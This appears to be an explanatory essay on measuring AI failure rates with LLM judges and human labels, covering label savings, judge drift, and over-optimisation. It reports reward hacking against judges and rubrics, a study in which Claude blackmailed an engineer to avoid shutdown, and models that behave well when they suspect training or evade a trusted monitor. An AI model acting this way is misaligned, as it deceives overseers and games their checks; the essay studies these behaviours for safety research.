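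A machine judge may flag the correct share of outputs as failures on average and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If 1% of outputs are failures and the judge flags a random 1%, its labels have zero correlation with the human labels.

A judge can also be informative about some cases even when its overall correlation with the true values is low. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, construct an example in which the judge's score rises with the true value in half of the cases and falls with it in the other half. The opposite correlations cancel, so the tuned version sets λ to zero. If developers use the judge's scores only in the first half, the variance of the estimate falls by up to 16%. They have to apply the same filter to the human-labelled sample and to the rest, or the estimate becomes biased.

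### Why the saving rarely exceeds a factor of two

New models may be better than the models that judge them. Dorner and colleagues prove that this limits how many human labels a judge can save. If the judge is right on at least half of the outputs, but no more often than the model under test, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2. Developers therefore need at least half as many human labels as they would without a judge, however many outputs the judge labels.

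With rare failures, simple counting leads to the same limit. The judge's mistakes are the failures it misses and the acceptable outputs it flags. If it makes at least as many mistakes as the model, then

failures missed + wrong flags ≥ failures missed + failures caught

so there are at least as many wrong flags as caught failures. At most half of the flags are right, and since ρ² is roughly that share multiplied by another share, it can't be much above one half.

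This condition is hard to meet in safety work when failures are rare. If a model fails on 0.1% of outputs, a judge has to be right on more than 99.9% of them to avoid the limit. The judge in the example is right on 98.2%, slightly better than the model's 97.8%. If adversarial training reduced the failure rate to 0.1% and the judge's two error rates stayed the same, its labels would help only as much as having about 5% more human labels, instead of 80% more.

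The limit has exceptions. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to a factor of four. Such a judge is realistic when checking an output is much easier than producing a good one, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialised judge. The proof also assumes that people read cases chosen at random, so the limit may not hold if the cases are chosen another way. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helps somewhat, but a similar limit applies to prediction-powered inference.

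In tests with 2024 models, Dorner and colleagues found that the possible reduction in human labels was often well below a factor of two. On multiple-choice questions with yes-or-no judgments, it exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Newer judges make fewer mistakes, but the models they judge have also become more accurate.

### How many outputs should people read?

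Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the question round and starts from the precision that developers want. If they would need n* human labels without a judge, they need n labels with one, where

n* = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

With ρ² = 0.7, for example, 65 human reviews and 2,000 judge labels are as good as 200 human reviews. More judge labels can't reduce the 65 human reviews below 60, because n never falls below n* × (1 − ρ²). With a weak judge, extra judge labels barely help. If ρ² is 0.1 and n* is 100, doubling the judge labels from 200 to 400 reduces the human reviews needed from 95 to 92.

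Developers have to guess ρ² beforehand, from a pilot or a similar judge. If they guess too high, they collect too few human labels.

Arawjo uses the same formula and offers rules of thumb from simulations. A judge is worth using from about ρ² = 0.4, where it helps as much as having roughly 50% more human labels, and isn't worth using below 0.2. People should label at least 15 cases for each version being compared, and preferably 30. Developers should tune the judge's prompt on cases outside this labeled sample. If they adjust the prompt after looking at the sample, the judge will do better on those cases than on others, and the correction will be too small.

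The target of 30 labels is much too low for rare failures. If 2% of outputs are failures, a random sample of 30 will contain none more than half the time.

The savings also depend on the judge's price. At the $1.80 per agent transcript mentioned earlier, 100,000 judge labels would cost $180,000. The 800 human labels they replace in the example would cost about $10,000 at $12.66 each, so buying those would be far cheaper unless the developers were running the judge on every transcript anyway. For short chatbot answers, however, Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, paid about $0.0016 for each label from a strong judge, so 100,000 labels would cost $160.

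### When the sample contains almost no failures

The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. It works if the sample contains a reasonable number of each kind of disagreement. But the example has only four missed failures, and if failures were rarer, the sample may contain none.

Suppose 0.1% of outputs are failures, and the judge flags half of them and no acceptable outputs. It then flags 0.05% of the 100,000 outputs. A random sample of 1,000 contains 0.5 missed failures on average, and about 61% of such samples contain none. In those samples, people and the judge agree on every output, so the plain correction and its estimated standard error are both zero. The estimated failure rate is then 0.05%, with an interval from 0.036% to 0.064%, which excludes the true rate of 0.1%.

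If developers find no missed failures in a sample of 1,000 outputs, the 3/n rule lets them conclude only that missed failures make up less than 0.3% of all outputs.

For samples with perfect agreement, Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases as a precaution, one false positive and one false negative. They cancel in the estimate but keep the standard error above zero. In this example, they would raise the upper end of the interval to about 0.33%, close to the answer from the 3/n rule. The bootstrap, a common technique that resamples the data to get an interval, is no substitute. In Arawjo's simulations with fewer than 100 cases, bootstrap intervals were too narrow nearly everywhere.

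Another approach is to rule out implausible error rates for the judge. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this in two steps:

1. They use the human-labelled sample to calculate a 75% range for the share of failures the judge catches and another for the share of acceptable outputs it wrongly flags. In the example with 22 failures, these would be about 70% to 88% and 1.1% to 2.0%.
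2. They look for the failure rate and the two error rates that best explain all the human and machine labels together, while keeping the error rates inside those ranges.

A 75% range misses the true value about a quarter of the time, which can bias the estimate. In return, the estimate varies less from sample to sample. Shen and colleagues report mean squared errors up to about 9% lower than those of comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when they also grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and treated each group separately. The gains were largest with few human labels. But a developer with a single sample can't tell whether the ranges contain the judge's true error rates.

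### Choosing which outputs people read

People labeling a random sample waste much of their time on outputs whose labels are easy to predict. In the first example, a random sample of 1,000 outputs contains about 970 unflagged ones, of which 99.6% are acceptable. Only about 30 are flagged, and their human labels are hard to predict because about 56% of flagged outputs are failures.

Developers can instead estimate the failure rate separately for flagged and unflagged outputs, then average the two rates with weights of 3% and 97%. The standard error is smallest when they divide the human labels in proportion to each group's size times the standard deviation of its labels, which here means reading about 190 flagged outputs and 810 unflagged ones. The standard error then falls to about 0.24 points, the same as 3,600 random human labels would give. That is well over twice the 1,000 labels used,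 but it doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, because their limit assumes that people read a random sample.

Active inference does the same with finer differences in uncertainty. Each output gets its own probability π of going to a person, which is higher where the judge's label is less certain. The estimate becomes

(mean judge label on all outputs) + (1/N) × (sum of (human − judge)/π over the outputs people read)

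Dividing by π corrects for the uneven selection, as in importance sampling. Most of the remaining error in the example comes from the 810 unflagged outputs, among which people would find only about three failures.

The gain can be much smaller in other settings. Kim also recommends more human reviews where the judge predicts people poorly, but finds that this reduces the number of reviews needed by at most 12.9%, even when ρ² is 0.8 for one group of cases and 0.1 for the other. Kim assumes that human labels vary equally in both groups. When failures are rare, human labels vary far more among the flagged outputs than among the rest, and most of the gain comes from this difference.

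The standard formulas assume that each choice of case to label is independent of previous results, so they may not hold when earlier labels guide the choice. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, developed a version that remains valid and used it to rank language models by which answers people prefer. In synthetic tests, it reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. They also proved that, under realistic conditions, some random sampling must continue as long as the judge is imperfect.

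How much adaptive selection helps isn't settled. Li cites a proof by Sfyraki and Wang that adaptive sampling driven by uncertainty is in the long run no better than a fixed budget for prediction-powered estimates of an average. The proof's conditions presumably exclude the example above, whose gain follows from ordinary survey arithmetic. But a developer shouldn't expect a factor of 3.6 without first checking, on a pilot sample, how much the groups differ.

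### When the judge changes

A correction applies only to the judge that labelled the sample. Many developers use a judge that runs on another company's servers, and the company may update it without telling them. If the measured failure rate then rises, the developers can't tell whether their own system got worse or the judge got stricter.

To separate the two, Li keeps 200 "anchor" cases and their human labels fixed. After every five new outputs, the current judge scores one anchor again. If the judge's scores on the anchors drift, the judge must have changed.

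Checking for drift after every score has the same problem as repeating safety tests, because each check is another chance for a wrong result. When Li repeated an ordinary test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every new anchor score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If it hasn't, the imaginary gambler's money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches ten times the starting sum is at most 10%. Developers can therefore look at the result as often as they like. (Li sets a higher bar than tenfold because several bets run at once.)

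Li tested this on two real changes to the judge. Replacing one Gemini model with another made the judge slightly more lenient, and the anchors revealed this in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores, which could make the monitored system look worse. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchors trigger an alarm before the main monitor does, or within 300 outputs afterwards. This was correct in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

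The anchors have to reveal a change in the judge quickly enough. In a simulated test with only 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often and with a shorter waiting period, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in most runs where the judge had changed.

Anchors can't show when an unchanged judge starts making more mistakes because the system's outputs have changed. HarmBench, for example, missed more harmful answers when they were written as stories, but its scores on a fixed set of anchors would have stayed the same. People have to keep labelling random samples of current outputs to detect the change, and developers can use those labels to calculate a new correction.

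## What happens when a model is trained against the estimator?

Training changes a model's outputs, whereas measuring its failure rate does not. If developers reward a model for outputs that a learned estimator passes, they also reward the failures that the estimator misses. Those failures become more common, and the estimator's accuracy on old outputs no longer applies to new ones.

Suppose only 10% of a model's answers to hard questions are acceptable. Another 89% are plainly wrong, and an LLM judge flags them all. In the remaining 1%, the model supports a wrong answer with a convincing invented source. The judge passes all of these, and it wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable answers. In each round of training, developers keep the answers the judge passes and train the model to produce such answers in the same proportions.

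| Rounds of training | Answers the judge passes | Answers that are acceptable | Verdicts that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 98% |
| 1 | 91% | 90% | 81% |
| 20 | 95% | 55% | 49% |
| 40 | 99% | 13% | 12% |

The first round helps greatly because it removes every failure the judge can detect. After that, the only failures left are invented sources, which pass slightly more often than acceptable answers do, so their share grows every round. The judge's rules stay the same throughout, and the model keeps improving according to the judge's verdicts.

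This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Reward hacking happens when training raises the bias. The Road Runner agent that waited in the top right corner to be killed had found such a weakness in its classifier.

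### Labels from the start of training

An early experiment showed why people have to keep labelling a model's new behaviour as it trains. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. People watched two clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent learned to maximise the reward that model predicted. As the agent's behaviour changed, people continued to compare new clips of it.

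The researchers also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning, using a program with access to the real score instead of people. Agents trained this way did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so the same rally kept going. The early clips presumably showed many points lost and very few won, so the reward model had learned only part of the task.

Refreshing the labels was cheap here. People took three to five seconds per comparison, and each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing. The researchers also halved the labeling rate each time the number of training steps doubled, so each doubling required the same number of new labels.

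### True quality rises and then falls

Developers want to know how far they can train before quality starts to fall. Measuring this with people would take a great many labels, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model instead of people and treated its scores as the true quality. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models.

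They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes. The researchers measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original model's using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality was close to

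best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. In best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. The smaller reward model's own score keeps rising, so it doesn't reveal the decline. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

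*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. A quadratic in d fit about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the fact that it rises and then falls.

Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more labels led to higher true quality and less over-optimisation. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but training four times on the same labels made no difference.

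Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the number of labels. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove in a simplified model that the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is how much answers vary in quality and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K is larger than the logarithm, more optimisation can't raise this limit and may do harm. The limit grows very slowly with M. If p is 1, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises it by only about 37%.

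In experiments over that range, the predicted growth fitted the results well, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. A large model supplied the labels here too. The proof also assumes that developers choose the pairs in advance, so it doesn't show how much they could gain from labels on the current model's outputs.

### Models that learned to satisfy a rubric

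Developers now often train models with an LLM judge and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular question. The judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model this way on medical and scientific questions, once with a weaker judge and once with a stronger one. A panel of three leading models then checked the criteria that the trained model had newly earned credit for.

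| | Cheap judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Stronger judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers, medicine | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers, science | 76% | 92% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| New credits that the whole panel rejected, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19% to 28% |

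With the weaker judge, the reward kept climbing while the panel's scores levelled off. The stronger judge wrongly gave credit about a seventh as often, and these mistakes didn't become more frequent during training. But both judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. Often they gave credit for an answer that met only some parts of a criterion.

A better judge also couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it compared the answers without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including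 something, and very little penalised errors or padding. As *RubricArmor* (2026) points out, if a rubric omits an essential criterion, an answer can violate that criterion without losing any reward.

No people judged the trained model's answers. In separate tests, the panel agreed with medical and scientific experts about as much as experts usually agree with each other. But the panel may make some of the same mistakes as the training judge.

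In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same rise and fall with other models. Every 20 training steps, they graded answers to new medical questions with both the training judge and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. Scores from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while scores from the training judge climbed to 72%. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

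### Which flaw does a model find first?

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to this. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a small model on mathematics problems against several LLM judges with known flaws. In 12 of the main runs, the model began to exploit its judge. Each time, it started with the flaw for which this product was highest:

how often the model produces such an answer at the start × how often the judge passes it

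The second number alone was enough to identify the right flaw in only six of the 12 runs. Another comparison used two related judges that were 98% and 93% accurate on ordinary answers. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs but the less accurate judge in only one.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an undeserved pass is often the only reward the model gets. The example of the invented sources is hard in the same way, because few of the original answers are acceptable. The model almost never produced the flawed answers by itself, so Lyu and colleagues had to train it to produce them some of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how soon exploitation would start in ordinary training.

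### What fresh labels can fix

Over-optimisation makes a judge's blind spot easier for people to find. In the first example, people who read 100 of the original answers find one invented source on average. They find ten after one round of training and 45 after 20 rounds. Developers can add these examples to the judge's instructions or use them to retrain a failure classifier, and each one costs far less to find than it would have before training.

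Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the value of doing this repeatedly. Suppose developers collect new labels and train a new reward model k times, and the language model moves a distance d/k each time. Adding up the k gains gives

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of refreshing. Each doubling of k adds the same benefit, but it also doubles the number of labels if every refresh needs the same number. The researchers didn't test this prediction, which assumes that α and β stay constant.

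One refresh is unlikely to be enough. In two 300-step runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the flaw that the model had exploited first, but the model began exploiting another only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

Fresh labels also do little about a rare failure that training doesn't make more common. Developers would still need a targeted search to find it.

### Using several estimators

Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the same comparisons. This needs no extra labels and helps with errors that the models don't share. Aouad and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and others that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

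Developers could be stricter and reward only answers that every judge passes. In the example, one judge that recognises invented sources would then be enough to remove them. But if three judges each wrongly flag 10% of acceptable answers, independently of one another, the model loses its reward for 27% of them. If all three miss invented sources, the extra judges don't help. Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges made nearly identical mistakes, which suggests that judges often miss the same problems.

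Yang and colleagues got some of the benefit of several judges from a single judge by ignoring a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time. Ignoring half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score for the largest model late in training from 50.4% to 57.4% on science and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine. The method needs no labels, but it only reduced the decline. On science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the method.

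### Knowing when to stop

Developers can limit optimisation by penalising a model for moving too far from where it started. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. Applying the penalty requires no labels, but developers can't use the estimator's score to work out how large it should be.

Human labels on the current model's outputs can show whether its answers are getting worse. Developers keep a fixed set of questions out of training, and people label the model's new answers to them at regular intervals. Detecting a drop from 90% acceptable answers to 85% takes about 500 labels per check, or 5,000 over ten checks. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 12,000 per check.

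Importance sampling could reduce these numbers, but developers shouldn't use the judge they are training against to choose the cases, because that judge gives its lowest risk scores to the failures that training favours.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no labels or outside judge. They gave the model the rubric and had it write answers, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. In all four main runs, this gap stopped closing within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. Developers could use the signal to decide when to pay for a human check. It can't reveal a failure that the rubric omits, because it compares the model only with the rubric.

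If developers repeatedly choose the version that does best on the human-labelled questions, they begin to optimise for those questions too. They then need another labelled set that they use only for the final measurement.

### Do labelled failures teach anything general?

A test can also lose its value when the training data resembles it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

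The researchers generated similar dilemmas, used an LLM judge to filter out those in which Claude didn't behave well, and trained the model on the remaining 10,000 or so. This reduced the rate only to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data brought it to about 1%. But training on such dilemmas didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that covered other situations, so developers who looked only at the original test would have thought the problem almost solved.

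A much less similar dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the test as with 85 million tokens of dilemmas, and did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. In the last step of making the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

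A model's earlier training also affects what it learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained two models on documents, each about a different description of how a model should behave, and then gave both models the same alignment training. The models could end up with different values.

Neither result involved large numbers of human labels, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods stop reward hacking. But both suggest that developers can't assume that training on examples of one kind of failure will remove other kinds. Redwood's adversarial training likewise made its filter harder to fool without measurably changing how often it missed ordinary injuries. Developers can test for this by keeping the labels for some kinds of failure out of training and using them only to check whether those failures become rarer anyway.

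### Failures that a search can't find

Some failures may never appear in any labelled data. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, a paper from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, gives several reasons why adversarial training could miss a catastrophic failure. Users may try inputs the developers never considered, or search harder than the developers did. A capable model might also behave well on purpose whenever it suspects it is in training. And if a failure is rare enough, even billions of samples may not contain one.

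The group proposes to estimate the probability of such a failure from the model's internal calculations, without finding an input that causes it. Suppose a program that detects catastrophes raises an alarm only when 20 internal quantities are all too large. If each is too large 1% of the time, and they vary independently, the probability of an alarm is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling.

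A simple version of the method works as follows:

1. Describe the range of possible inputs with a probability distribution, such as a bell curve in many dimensions.
2. Calculate approximately how the first layer of the network transforms this distribution, and describe the result with another bell curve.
3. Repeat this for each layer of the model and then of the detector.
4. Read off the probability that the detector raises an alarm.

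Developers could then train the model to reduce this probability. The group hopes the method would also expose a model that only pretends to be safe. Such a model would occasionally misjudge whether it was in training, so its estimated probability of a catastrophe should be higher than a safe model's.

The approximations can be badly wrong. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no value from the input, and the next layer recalculates it and checks whether the two results match. They always match, but a method that describes each layer separately doesn't keep track of where the first value came from, so it treats the two as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match. The group considers this layer-by-layer version fundamentally flawed and presents it mainly to explain the idea. When the group published the proposal, its methods hadn't yet outperformed importance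 sampling in experiments.

The proposal also needs a detector for catastrophic actions, and nobody yet knows how to build a reliable one. The group suggests giving a weaker, trusted AI extra time to examine each action and question the stronger model about it. If the detector has even a small chance of catching a catastrophic action, the estimate can still separate dangerous models from safe ones. But a dangerous model can look safe here too if the detector has no chance and the stronger model can predict this.
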